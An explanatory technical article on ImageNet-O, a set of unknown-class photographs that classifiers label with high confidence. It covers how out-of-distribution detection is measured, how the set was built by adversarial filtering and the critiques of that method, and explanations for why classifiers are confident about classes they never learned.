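# Confident predictions on images of unknown classes: ImageNet-O and out-of-distribution detection

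## Classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and how detection of unknown classes is measured

An image classifier assigns each photograph one label from a list that its developers fixed before training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying photographs of things that no label on the list describes. This is difficult because classifiers often label such photographs with high confidence. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao et al., 2019) introduced ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 such photographs that a standard classifier labeled with high confidence.

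### From photograph to label

Take a photograph of a dog, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. It enters the network as about 150,000 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Layer after layer of arithmetic condenses them into a shorter list, the feature vector, which is the network's internal description of the image. In ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, the feature vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer computes a weighted sum of those entries for each label on the list. The result for a label is its logit, a raw number that can be negative or positive and has no fixed scale. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

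$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where z_k is the logit of label k and K is the number of labels. The label with the largest probability is the top label, and the classifier outputs it.

If the list holds only dog, cat and truck, the dog photograph might produce logits of 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2, so the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Because exponentials grow fast, raising the dog logit from 5 to 7 increases its probability to 98%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 1, −1 and −3 give the same probabilities as 5, 3 and 1. A photograph that fits every label badly can therefore still get a high probability for one of them, as long as that label's logit is well above the others.

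A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot output "none of these", because some logit is always the largest and the probabilities always add up to 100%. If a classifier of cats and dogs is given a photograph of an aeroplane, one of the two labels must get at least 50%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, and point out that the classifier may be confident as well as wrong if the aeroplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. With 1,000 labels, the minimum for the top label is only 0.1%, so the classifier could spread probability evenly across the labels, but ordinary training on known classes never rewards this.

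Classifiers with a fixed list of labels rely on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes as the closed-world assumption, that every image they receive in use comes from the same distribution as the training images. This assumption fails easily. The paper gives the example of somebody uploading a selfie to a food classifier.

### Known and unknown classes

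A known class is one on the list of labels a classifier is trained on, and ordinary images of it are in-distribution (ID). An unknown class is one not on the list, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) image contains no object of any known class. Whether an image is OOD depends on the classifier as well as the image. For example, a photograph of a dog is ID for a classifier of pets but OOD for a classifier of cars and trucks.

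Some researchers now count an image as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly, according to *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023). Under this newer definition, a photo of a badly lit dog mistaken for a cat is OOD, and the task becomes detecting errors of every kind. ImageNet-O and similar test sets use the older definition, under which an image is OOD if its class is not on the classifier's list of labels.

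Unknown classes vary in how much they resemble known ones. Most ImageNet classifiers learn the label triceratops but not *Tyrannosaurus rex*, so a photograph of a model T. rex is a near-distribution image, since it looks much like a known class. A close-up of woven cloth is a far-distribution image. Benchmarks define the boundary between near and far differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses "near" for test sets that differ from the training data only in their classes, and "far" for those that also look obviously different in style. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), groups test sets by meaning or by how difficult they proved in practice. When test sets are grouped by difficulty, poor results on the near group are partly due to how the group was chosen.

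Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, as with the T. rex photograph, where no label on the list is right. Covariate shift is a change in how images of the same classes look, as with a pencil sketch of a triceratops, for which "triceratops" is still the right answer. If x is the image and y is its label, covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x), while under semantic shift the training and test sets share no labels. A good system should label the sketch and reject the T. rex. When Zhang and colleagues required both, nearly all the methods they tested did markedly worse.

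The distinction between an unknown class and an unusual example of a known class can be unclear. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. It may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is an unusual example of a known class and "dog" is a reasonable answer.

Neighbouring fields work on similar problems under other names:

- Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one category and flags departures from it, such as a scratch on a factory part, without sorting the normal items into classes.
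- Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and reject unknown ones, and usually tests this by splitting a single dataset, for instance training on six of the ten digits and holding back four.
- OOD detection, for classifiers, has the same aim, but normally keeps a whole dataset as the known classes and takes the unknown ones from other datasets.

In their survey, Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as one problem with two testing traditions, but they note that open-set recognition discourages extra training data, which OOD detection allows.

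### WordNet and the two ImageNets

Most of the classifiers in this literature learned their classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose classes come from WordNet. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms ("synsets"), one for each concept, and links the sets by relations of meaning. The main link between nouns is "is a kind of", which arranges them in a hierarchy. For example, a sugar maple is a kind of maple, a maple is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant.

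ImageNet's makers attached photographs to 21,841 of these synsets. They searched for images online using each synset's synonyms, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the concept. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the total as 14,197,122 images. The full collection is called ImageNet-21K, or ImageNet-22K in some papers.

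The organisers of a yearly competition selected ImageNet-1K from the larger ImageNet dataset. They chose 1,000 classes, none of which is an ancestor of another in ImageNet's hierarchy, and have kept the list unchanged since 2012. ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class, and 50 validation images per class for testing. Some classes are very fine-grained, including 120 dog breeds, so a breed the organisers left out will look much like one they included.

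The remaining 20,000 or so classes of ImageNet-21K are an obvious source of unknown-class images, because the same people gathered them by the same procedure, so a detector cannot succeed just by reacting to a change of style. Hendrycks and colleagues drew ImageNet-O from them for that reason. However, each image has only one label, which may not be the most specific one that applies. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) shows two pictures of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal". A class can therefore be missing from the list of 1,000 while its pictures show known objects. For example, "frozen dessert" is not on the list, but its pictures may show ice cream, which is a known class.

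### Scores, thresholds and three measures

A detector gives each image a detection score, a single number that should be higher for images that seem to belong to known classes. It accepts the image as known if the score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. The simplest detection score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability that the classifier gives its top label. MSP is a post-hoc score, which means that it can be computed from a trained classifier without retraining.

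Raising the threshold rejects more unknown images but also more known ones, so a single count of errors can't measure a detector's quality. Accuracy is also misleading when unknown images are rare, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. If one image in a hundred is unknown, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. Researchers mostly report three other measures, all of which can be computed from ten images with invented scores.

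| Image | Class | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | known | 0.98 |
| Violin | known | 0.95 |
| T. rex | unknown | 0.93 |
| Tricycle | known | 0.91 |
| Ice cream | known | 0.84 |
| Triceratops | known | 0.72 |
| Capacitor | unknown | 0.66 |
| Candle | known | 0.55 |
| Fried egg | unknown | 0.48 |
| Verdigris | unknown | 0.31 |

**FPR95** is the share of unknown-class images that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of known-class images. Lower is better. The name is short for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Known images count as the positives, so accepting an unknown one is a false positive. Accepting five of the six known images would give a true positive rate of only 83%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.55 to include the sixth, the candle. At that threshold, the detector also accepts two of the four unknown images, the T. rex and the capacitor,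 so the FPR95 is 50%.

FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring known images. If the candle had scored 0.70, the threshold would have been 0.70, the capacitor would have been below it, and FPR95 would have fallen from 50% to 25%. With thousands of known images, no single image matters this much, but the least typical few per cent still set the threshold.

Papers define this metric differently. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the definition above. *MorphSNN* (2026) treats unknown images as the positives, so it reports the share of known images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of unknown ones. In the table, catching all four unknown images requires a threshold above 0.93. That threshold also rejects four of the six known images, so the result is 67% instead of 50%. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which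 definition each paper uses.

**AUROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve stands for one threshold, with its height giving the share of known images accepted and its horizontal position the share of unknown images accepted. It equals the chance that a random known-class image scores higher than a random unknown-class image. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Two known images outscore the T. rex, five outscore the capacitor, and all six outscore both the fried egg and the verdigris, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 79%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Swapping which group counts as positive doesn't change the AUROC, provided the scores change sign too.

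**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve, here with unknown images as the positives. As we flag images one at a time, starting from the lowest score, precision is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and recall is the share of all unknown images flagged so far. The verdigris and the fried egg come first, and precision is 100% at both. The candle is next and is a false alarm, so precision is three out of four at the capacitor. It falls to four out of eight at the T. rex. The usual way to compute the area is to average the precision at those four points, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 4, or 81%.

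An AUPR is hard to interpret without its chance level, which is the share of positives in the test data, 40% for the ten images in the table. If the test held ten copies of every known image, AUROC would stay at 79% and FPR95 at 50%, but AUPR would fall to 58% and its chance level to about 6%. On ImageNet-O the chance level is about 16.67%, since the test mixes its 2,000 images with 10,000 of known classes. AUPR also depends on which images are treated as positives. The 2022 version of OpenOOD reports it with known images as the positives, which for the ten images in the table gives an AUPR of 86% against a chance level of 60%.

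### The first baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP as a detection score in the same paper, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2017. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They argued that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence but still useful for ranking images. Given pure random noise, a classifier of handwritten digits assigned its top label a probability of 91% on average, but real digits usually scored higher than the noise, and the AUROC was 90%.

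AUROC reached 95% when a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was tested with photographs of scenes as the unknown images. These were far-distribution tests. The paper's text experiments were closer to the near-distribution case, because Hendrycks and Gimpel held back some subjects of a collection and trained on the rest. Detection was harder for five held-back newsgroups, where AUROC was 75%, but almost as easy as in the image tests for held-back subjects in two sets of Reuters news stories, where AUROC was 92% and 95%.

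They offered the method as a baseline and hoped that later research would surpass it. The 2021 survey still found it "nontrivial to surpass". In 2023, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested the MSP and eight other detection scores on 13 network architectures. The modern scores improved very little on the MSP for photographs of new classes.

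## How ImageNet-O was built and what the first tests found

Hendrycks and Gimpel mostly tested the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on images that looked nothing like the classifier's training data, and later researchers did the same with ImageNet classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues list the usual stand-ins for unknown classes: close-ups from the Describable Textures Dataset, scenes from Places365, and synthetic blobs. They built ImageNet-O to provide harder, more realistic images of unknown classes.

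### Why the images come from ImageNet-21K

Pictures of textures and scenes differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides their classes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that some differ so much that a detector can reject them using local pixel statistics alone, without any information about what they show. The unused classes of ImageNet-21K largely avoid this problem because their images were collected in the same way as those of the known classes. They also cover far more concepts than a set of textures does.

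Later experiments suggest the worry was justified. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's label stayed the same, but the photograph's ranking dropped by 38.4% under one recent detection score and by 39.6% under another. They also compared photographs of unknown classes with paintings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes, matched by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image. The recent scores reacted more strongly to the renditions. A detector like that would do well on texture close-ups for reasons largely unrelated to classes.

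Taking the unknown classes from ImageNet-21K creates two problems. A model trained on the full collection has already learned the supposedly unknown classes, which makes the test trivial, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise researchers to train only on ImageNet-1K. Some unknown classes also overlap in meaning with known ones. Yang and colleagues point out that ImageNet-O has images of "pastry dough", while "dough" is a known class.

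### Selecting the images

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded ImageNet-21K, deleted the ImageNet-1K classes, and ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images. They chose that network because it was widely used. They kept the images to which it gave an ImageNet-1K label with high confidence, then selected the clear ones by hand. They do not report the confidence threshold.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects of several classes, and ordinary annotators can't keep hundreds of classes in mind while they look at a picture. For the last step, graduate students therefore memorised the classes and spent several months selecting images for ImageNet-O and a sister set. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a thesis by co-author Steven Basart, each image had to show a single, recognisable instance of its class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, still found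 objects of known classes in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they inspected.

Besides the T. rex that resembles a triceratops, the finished set has images from the classes "verdigris", the green crust on weathered copper, and "photosphere", the visible surface of the sun. Verdigris is hardly an object, and its pictures have much in common with the texture close-ups that ImageNet-O was meant to avoid. They count as near-distribution mainly because of how ImageNet's makers collected them.

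Hendrycks and colleagues also chose 200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes to count as known in the test, aiming to cover most of its broad categories. These are largely household objects, tools, instruments and food, with only 16 animals, counting brain coral and the triceratops. They include none of ImageNet-1K's dog breeds, so the test largely does not measure whether a detector can distinguish an unlisted breed from a listed one. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the ResNet-50 used to select the images was also a classifier for these 200 classes.

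The sister set, ImageNet-A, applies the same idea to known classes, with 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 labels wrongly. For dragonflies, for example, the ResNet-50 filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925. A second filter, which limited how often the same confusion could appear, left 1,452, and the students chose 80 of those.

### The test

The test restricts classifiers to the 200 reference labels. For a 1,000-class network, this usually means discarding the other 800 logits before applying softmax, according to *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), a later study that follows the same protocol.

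Removing the labels outside the 200 reference labels can give an image a much more confident label in the test than the same network would give it in ordinary use. Suppose the full classifier gives a photograph of a T. rex 45% for triceratops, 15% spread over other reference labels, and 40% for labels outside the 200, such as Komodo dragon. Without that 40%, triceratops has 45 of the remaining 60 points, so its probability rises to 75%.

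The known images are the 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs of the 200 classes. The detection score is the MSP, and the measure is AUPR. The chance level is 16.67%, because 2,000 of the 12,000 images are from ImageNet-O.

A score can do worse than random if it ranks unknown images above known ones, but AUPR cannot fall all the way to zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that no ranking can reach certain combinations of precision and recall, and that the size of this region depends only on the share of positives. For ImageNet-O, the worst possible ranking flags all 10,000 known images before the first unknown one. Precision at the i-th unknown image is then i/(10,000 + i), and the average is

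$$\frac{1}{2000}\sum_{i=1}^{2000}\frac{i}{10000+i} \approx 8.8\%$$

The scale therefore runs from about 8.8% to 100%, and a result slightly below 16.67% means the classifier was slightly more confident about unknown images than about known ones.

The test leaves out classifiers with an extra "background" label for everything that fits no other class. According to the thesis, this is because ImageNet has no such class, though a network trained with one might assign ImageNet-O images to it.

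### The first results

*Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, reports scores for 27 networks, ten of which appear below. ResNeXt and Res2Net are modified versions of ResNet. DeiT is a vision transformer, which does not use the convolutions the others rely on. All the results date from 2021 or earlier.

| Network | ImageNet-O (AUPR, %) | ImageNet-A (accuracy, %) |
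|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.2 | 1.2 |
| AlexNet | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| VGG-19 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 17.4 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 20.5 | 10.2 |
| DeiT-small | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base | 24.8 | 28.2 |

Ten of the 27 networks scored below chance. Larger networks did better within each family, and changing the architecture helped more than anything else the authors tried. Even so, DeiT-base was only about eight points above chance. Scores on ImageNet-A rose much faster than scores on ImageNet-O.

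More training data did not reliably help. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Places365 and then on ImageNet-1K, hoping it would learn different features from scenes. Its AUPR was 14.9%, lower than without Places365. Training first on ImageNet-21K raised AUPR to 21.9%, but that collection contains the ImageNet-O images. Data augmentation, such as blending two training photographs or covering part of one, hardly helped either.

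The authors also tried three other ways of detecting unknown images:

- MaxLogit uses the largest logit as the detection score, without softmax. It reduced AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8% on one network and raised it from 20.5% to 20.6% on another. Over more than ten networks it was slightly worse than the MSP.
- A confidence branch is an extra output that the network learns to use as an estimate of its own reliability. With a ResNet-50 it got 14.3%, about two points less than the MSP.
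- Rotation prediction trains the network to work out how far someone has turned an image, as a second task alongside labelling. It left ResNet-50's AUPR at 16.2%.

The first tests left out two well-known methods, Outlier Exposure and ODIN. Outlier Exposure, which trains on a separate collection of unknown images, was excluded because its inventors had not got it to work on ImageNet-1K at full resolution. ODIN, which adjusts both the input and the softmax, was excluded because it needs tuning on unknown images. The early results cover only the MSP and three alternatives, one of them closely related to the MSP, so they rule out much less than they might seem to.

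### What selecting for errors does to a test

Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 50 out of 1,000 unknown images, an error rate of 5%. If someone then tests the same detector on only those 50 images, its error rate is 100%.

ImageNet-O contains only images to which ResNet-50 assigned a high maximum softmax probability (MSP). ResNet-50 therefore necessarily scores poorly on it when the MSP is used for detection, and the result doesn't show how often a classifier would be confident about a randomly chosen unknown image. Estimating that would require at least the number of images the filter examined and the number it kept. ImageNet-O is useful as a collection of hard cases, but an FPR95 or AUPR measured on it does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

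This method is called adversarial filtration, or adversarial filtering, and researchers had already used it on language tests. *SWAG* (2018) describes a version for multiple-choice questions. A classifier trains on part of the data, the algorithm replaces wrong answers that the classifier easily detects with ones it misclassifies, and the cycle repeats. Filtering in language research usually removes the easiest examples, but Hendrycks and colleagues went further and kept only the hardest.

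Tests built this way can quickly become easy for new models. When SWAG was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT reached 86%. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) recount this episode in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and report something similar for ImageNet-A. They plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against ordinary ImageNet accuracy for a large collection of classifiers and found a sharp bend at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network used to filter the images. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet performed close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate networks each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They concluded that filtering may produce tests that are hard only for existing models. ImageNet-O scores show no such jump,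 at least among the networks of 2021.

In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) call ImageNet-O "strongly biased" because its makers defined a hard image as one that was hard for ResNet-50 with the MSP. Of the 525 publicly available classifiers they tested on it, ResNet-50 did worst, and many of the others did quite well.

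This doesn't fit perfectly with the 2021 results, in which ResNet-18, ResNet-34, AlexNet and two other networks scored lower than ResNet-50. The discrepancy may be partly because Galil and colleagues measure detection by AUROC instead of AUPR, and partly because the two groups tested different ResNet-50s. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new one from scratch as their baseline, while Galil and colleagues used published weights, which may be much closer to the network used for the filtering. If so, the filtering mainly lowers the score of that particular trained network, and lowers the score of a newly trained ResNet-50 less.

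Detection performance depends on the score as well as the network. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared nine scores on a 101-layer variant of ResNet. One of them, Residual, measures how far an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training images mostly vary, without using the logits. The table gives AUROC for Residual and the MSP on four test sets. The images in the first three were not selected for fooling a classifier.

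| Unknown images | MSP (AUROC, %) | Residual (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 87.9 | 76.8 |
| Textures | 79.8 | 97.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 57.1 | 81.6 |

On ImageNet-O the MSP falls more than 20 points below its worst result elsewhere, while Residual stays within its usual range. This would make sense if filtering the images by the MSP handicaps that score. Wang and colleagues instead argue that the step from feature vector to logits discards information that detectors need. The texture results support their explanation, since Residual also does best there and nobody filtered those images by confidence. Both explanations are probably partly right, and ImageNet-O alone can't separate their effects. A ranking of detection scores on ImageNet-O will probably favour those least similar to the MSP.

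Filtering can also increase the share of mislabeled examples in a test set. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four English-language test sets with each of 18 language models in turn. The surviving examples were disproportionately ones on which human annotators disagreed. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly when it shared its origins with the filtering model. ImageNet-O could have the same labeling problem. If a photograph from a supposedly unknown class actually shows a known object, a good classifier will label it confidently and correctly, and the filter will keep it.

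### What transfer to other classifiers shows

Hendrycks and colleagues' main reply to the charge of bias is that the images also fool networks that were not used to select them, which they call transfer. Seven of the ten networks that scored below chance were not versions of ResNet-50. These seven included AlexNet and VGG-16, whose designs are quite different from ResNet-50's.

The near-chance scores of so many networks are good evidence that image classifiers share many of their confident mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, an image that fooled ResNet-50 would be no more likely than any other to fool VGG-16, and VGG-16 would do about as well on ImageNet-O as on unfiltered images from the same classes. It was not guaranteed that images that fooled one network would fool others. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in language research, examples that fooled BERT had not reliably fooled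 GPT-1, a weaker model.

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it, show the same mixture of transfer and bias. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, collected photographs on which a detector called EfficientDet-D7 was wrong with a confidence above 80%. Human annotators then discarded unclear cases, leaving 7,934 of 43,860 images. EfficientDet-D7 scored 74.5% lower on these than on a standard test, while an older detector, Faster RCNN, scored only 36.3% lower. Most of this difference arises because EfficientDet-D7, the detector used to select the images, had a much higher score on the standard test. On the selected images, the two detectors scored almost the same, at 13.5 and 13.6 points. Four other detectors that were not used in the selection scored 60% to 72% lower than on the standard test.

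Transfer doesn't show how common such images are, because the selection process removed that information. It also doesn't identify the cause of the shared mistakes. Nearly all the networks in the 2021 comparison had learned from the same 1.28 million photographs, so the cause could be the training data, the way networks learn from a fixed list of labels, or both. Some of the transfer is also spurious. When an ImageNet-O image contains a known object, different classifiers may agree on a confident label because the label is right.

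Galil and colleagues designed an alternative that adapts to each classifier. For every unknown class in a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, they average the confidence that a given classifier assigns to 150 images. They sort the classes by this average and select groups of 1,000 classes at eleven levels of difficulty, from easiest to hardest. They then test the classifier on 50 other images from each class. Because these images are separate from those used to set the difficulty, none is included just because it happened to score unusually high. Each classifier is still tested on classes that are hard for it in particular, but this now applies equally to every classifier, and the easier levels measure performance that ImageNet-O can't.

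With this method, most unknown classes fell at every level of difficulty, depending on which of the 525 classifiers was tested. Difficulty therefore depends a good deal on the network, which limits how far anyone should generalise from images chosen with a single ResNet-50. But some classes were hard for nearly all the classifiers. The viceroy butterfly looks much like the monarch, a known class, except for a black line across its hindwing. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

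## Why a classifier is confident about a class it never learned

A viceroy looks so much like a monarch that a confident mistake is easy to understand. No known class resembles verdigris that closely, yet ResNet-50 was also confident about the verdigris photographs in ImageNet-O. Researchers have proposed several explanations for confidence on unknown classes, but one of the best known, a theorem about ReLU networks, hardly applies to ImageNet-O.

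### Softmax only compares the known labels with each other

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives one photograph the logits 9, 4 and 2, and another the logits 6, 1 and −1. The second photograph has less evidence for every label. Softmax still gives the first label 99.2% in both cases, because the gaps between the logits are the same:

$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{4}+e^{2}} = \frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{1}+e^{-1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5}+e^{-7}} \approx 0.992$$

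The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can't separate these two photographs at any threshold, though a score that keeps the size of the logits could.

Weaker evidence sometimes reduces confidence. If every entry of the feature vector halves, every logit halves too (ignoring the last layer's added constants). Logits of 9, 4 and 2 become 4.5, 2 and 1, the gaps shrink, and the top probability falls to 89.9%. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) notes that images of unknown classes tend to produce smaller feature vectors. This is one reason the MSP works as well as it does. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) adds a second condition for high confidence, which is that the features occur in a combination typical of some known class.

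Most ImageNet-O images probably produce a large logit for some known label, as well as a large gap. If most of them had small logits and large gaps, the largest logit should have detected them much better than the MSP. In the first tests it did slightly worse, even though Hendrycks and colleagues had put the MSP at a disadvantage by selecting images that score high on it. Softmax can't explain the large logits, because it is applied after they are computed.

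Better calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly labels 90% of the images to which it gives 90% confidence. But this holds only for a particular mix of images. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to 1,000 photographs of known classes and labels 900 of them correctly. If it then receives 200 photographs of unknown classes and is equally confident about them, all 200 labels are wrong, and its accuracy at that confidence drops to 75% even though the classifier hasn't changed. Its training loss depended only on the probability it gave to the correct label of each training image, so training didn't constrain its answers on unknown classes.

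Li and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as confusing two kinds of uncertainty. The MSP measures uncertainty about which known label is right, but not about whether any of them is. A blurry photograph of a dog may fit several of ImageNet's 120 breeds equally well, so its top probability is low although its class is certainly known. A viceroy gets a high top probability because it fits only one label, even though the classifier never learned its class.

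### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks becomes almost certain of some label if the input is scaled up far enough. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ResNet-50 and most other convolutional networks apply it after many of their layers.

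The other steps in such a network, including convolution and pooling, are also linear or made of linear pieces. The whole computation from pixels to logits is therefore piecewise affine: the space of possible inputs divides into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and inside region l the logits are

$$f(x) = V^{l}x + a^{l}$$

where V^l is a matrix with one row for each label and a^l is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Then, for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a label k such that

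$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

and the probability of label k approaches 100% as α grows without limit.

The proof follows the point βx along a straight line from the origin through x as β increases. Each region is convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. In that last region, the logit of label k is β(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the label's row in the matrix, so every logit changes at a constant rate in β. Labels k and r have the same rate only if (v_k − v_r) · x = 0, which holds for a negligible set of inputs when the rows differ. For all other inputs, one label's logit grows faster than the rest, and as β grows, its increasing lead brings its softmax probability close to 100%.

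For example, if three logits grow at rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the constants are zero, the top label gets 37% at β = 1, 67% at β = 10 and 99.995% at β = 100. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, a common way to improve calibration, only delays this rise in confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of the softmax output can prevent it.

But the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. A photograph whose brightest value is 0.8 can be scaled up by a factor of at most 1.25, which only makes it brighter. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pearce and colleagues argue that the theorem seems intuitive because of diagrams with two-dimensional data, where scaling up a training example is the most obvious way to make an outlier. They doubt that a brightened handwritten digit should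 count as out-of-distribution.

Within the range of real images, however, confidence often falls as inputs become less like the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. Across eight datasets, the predictions drifted towards the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each label in the training data, which is about 0.1% per label for ImageNet-1K. As the inputs became less familiar, the signals in the later layers weakened until the network's constant terms largely determined the output.

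This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens at unlimited distance. Kang and colleagues did not find the drift for adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead a network. Because they studied covariate shift, their results bear more directly on a sketch of a triceratops than on a photograph of a T. rex. Even so, their findings make distance from the training data an unlikely cause of the confidence on ImageNet-O, because images whose predictions drifted towards 0.1% per label would not have passed a filter for high confidence.

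The transformer results in the first ImageNet-O tests support the same conclusion. The theorem doesn't cover DeiT, because DeiT relies on attention, which is not piecewise affine, but DeiT-base still did little better than chance.

### Features that known and unknown classes share

Pearce and colleagues also estimated why detection fails when a small ResNet is trained on one simple dataset and tested on images from four others. Confidence in regions away from the training data and inherently ambiguous known images together lowered AUROC by 4.2 points on average, while overlap between the features of known and unknown images lowered it by 7.4. If two images produce the same feature vector, they get the same logits, and no post-hoc score computed from that vector can tell them apart.

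Some overlap is likely because training favours whatever features separate the known classes. A triceratops has horns and a frill, but it is the only dinosaur in ImageNet-1K, so a classifier may do just as well with features that any large dinosaur would activate. Training then does little to teach it what distinguishes a triceratops from a T. rex.

Pearce and colleagues demonstrated the effect of such features with a classifier trained on images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels. They ran about 100 million random patterns through it and collected the ones with the highest confidence for each digit. These patterns were noisy, but all contained traces of the digits.

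In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on the logits succeed mainly because they respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Each entry of the feature vector roughly measures how strongly some visual pattern is present. A new kind of object usually activates fewer of the entries that count towards any label, so its largest logit is lower. On this account, if a detector flags a bicycle bell that the classifier never learned about, it does so mainly because the image has few familiar features.

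They trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and counted the features that each image activated above a fixed level. Images of the six known classes activated about ten such features on average, and images of the other four classes activated about six.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features describe the object or its background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight object classes from the PASCAL collection, including birds, dogs and trains, and held back seven others, including cats and buses. They blurred the object in each photograph of a known class and left the background sharp. Any feature that changed had to depend at least partly on the object. The blurring preserved the object's outline, so they may have missed features that respond only to outlines.

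They used these features to work out why the largest logit was lower for the held-back classes. In the photograph where this logit was lowest, features that normally detect the known object and count in favour of its label accounted for a drop of 6.2 units compared with the average for that label. Features that count against the label, and that the known object normally suppresses, accounted for another 1.1. All other features together accounted for less than 0.2.

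Across all 857 photographs of held-back classes, the features that detect the known object accounted for nearly all the variation in the largest logit. In the photographs that the classifier ranked as most familiar, these features contributed more to the logit than they did for an average image of the known class. ImageNet-O's filter selected photographs like these, so the contribution of these features is the best available explanation for their large logits, although Dietterich and Guyer did not test ImageNet-O itself.

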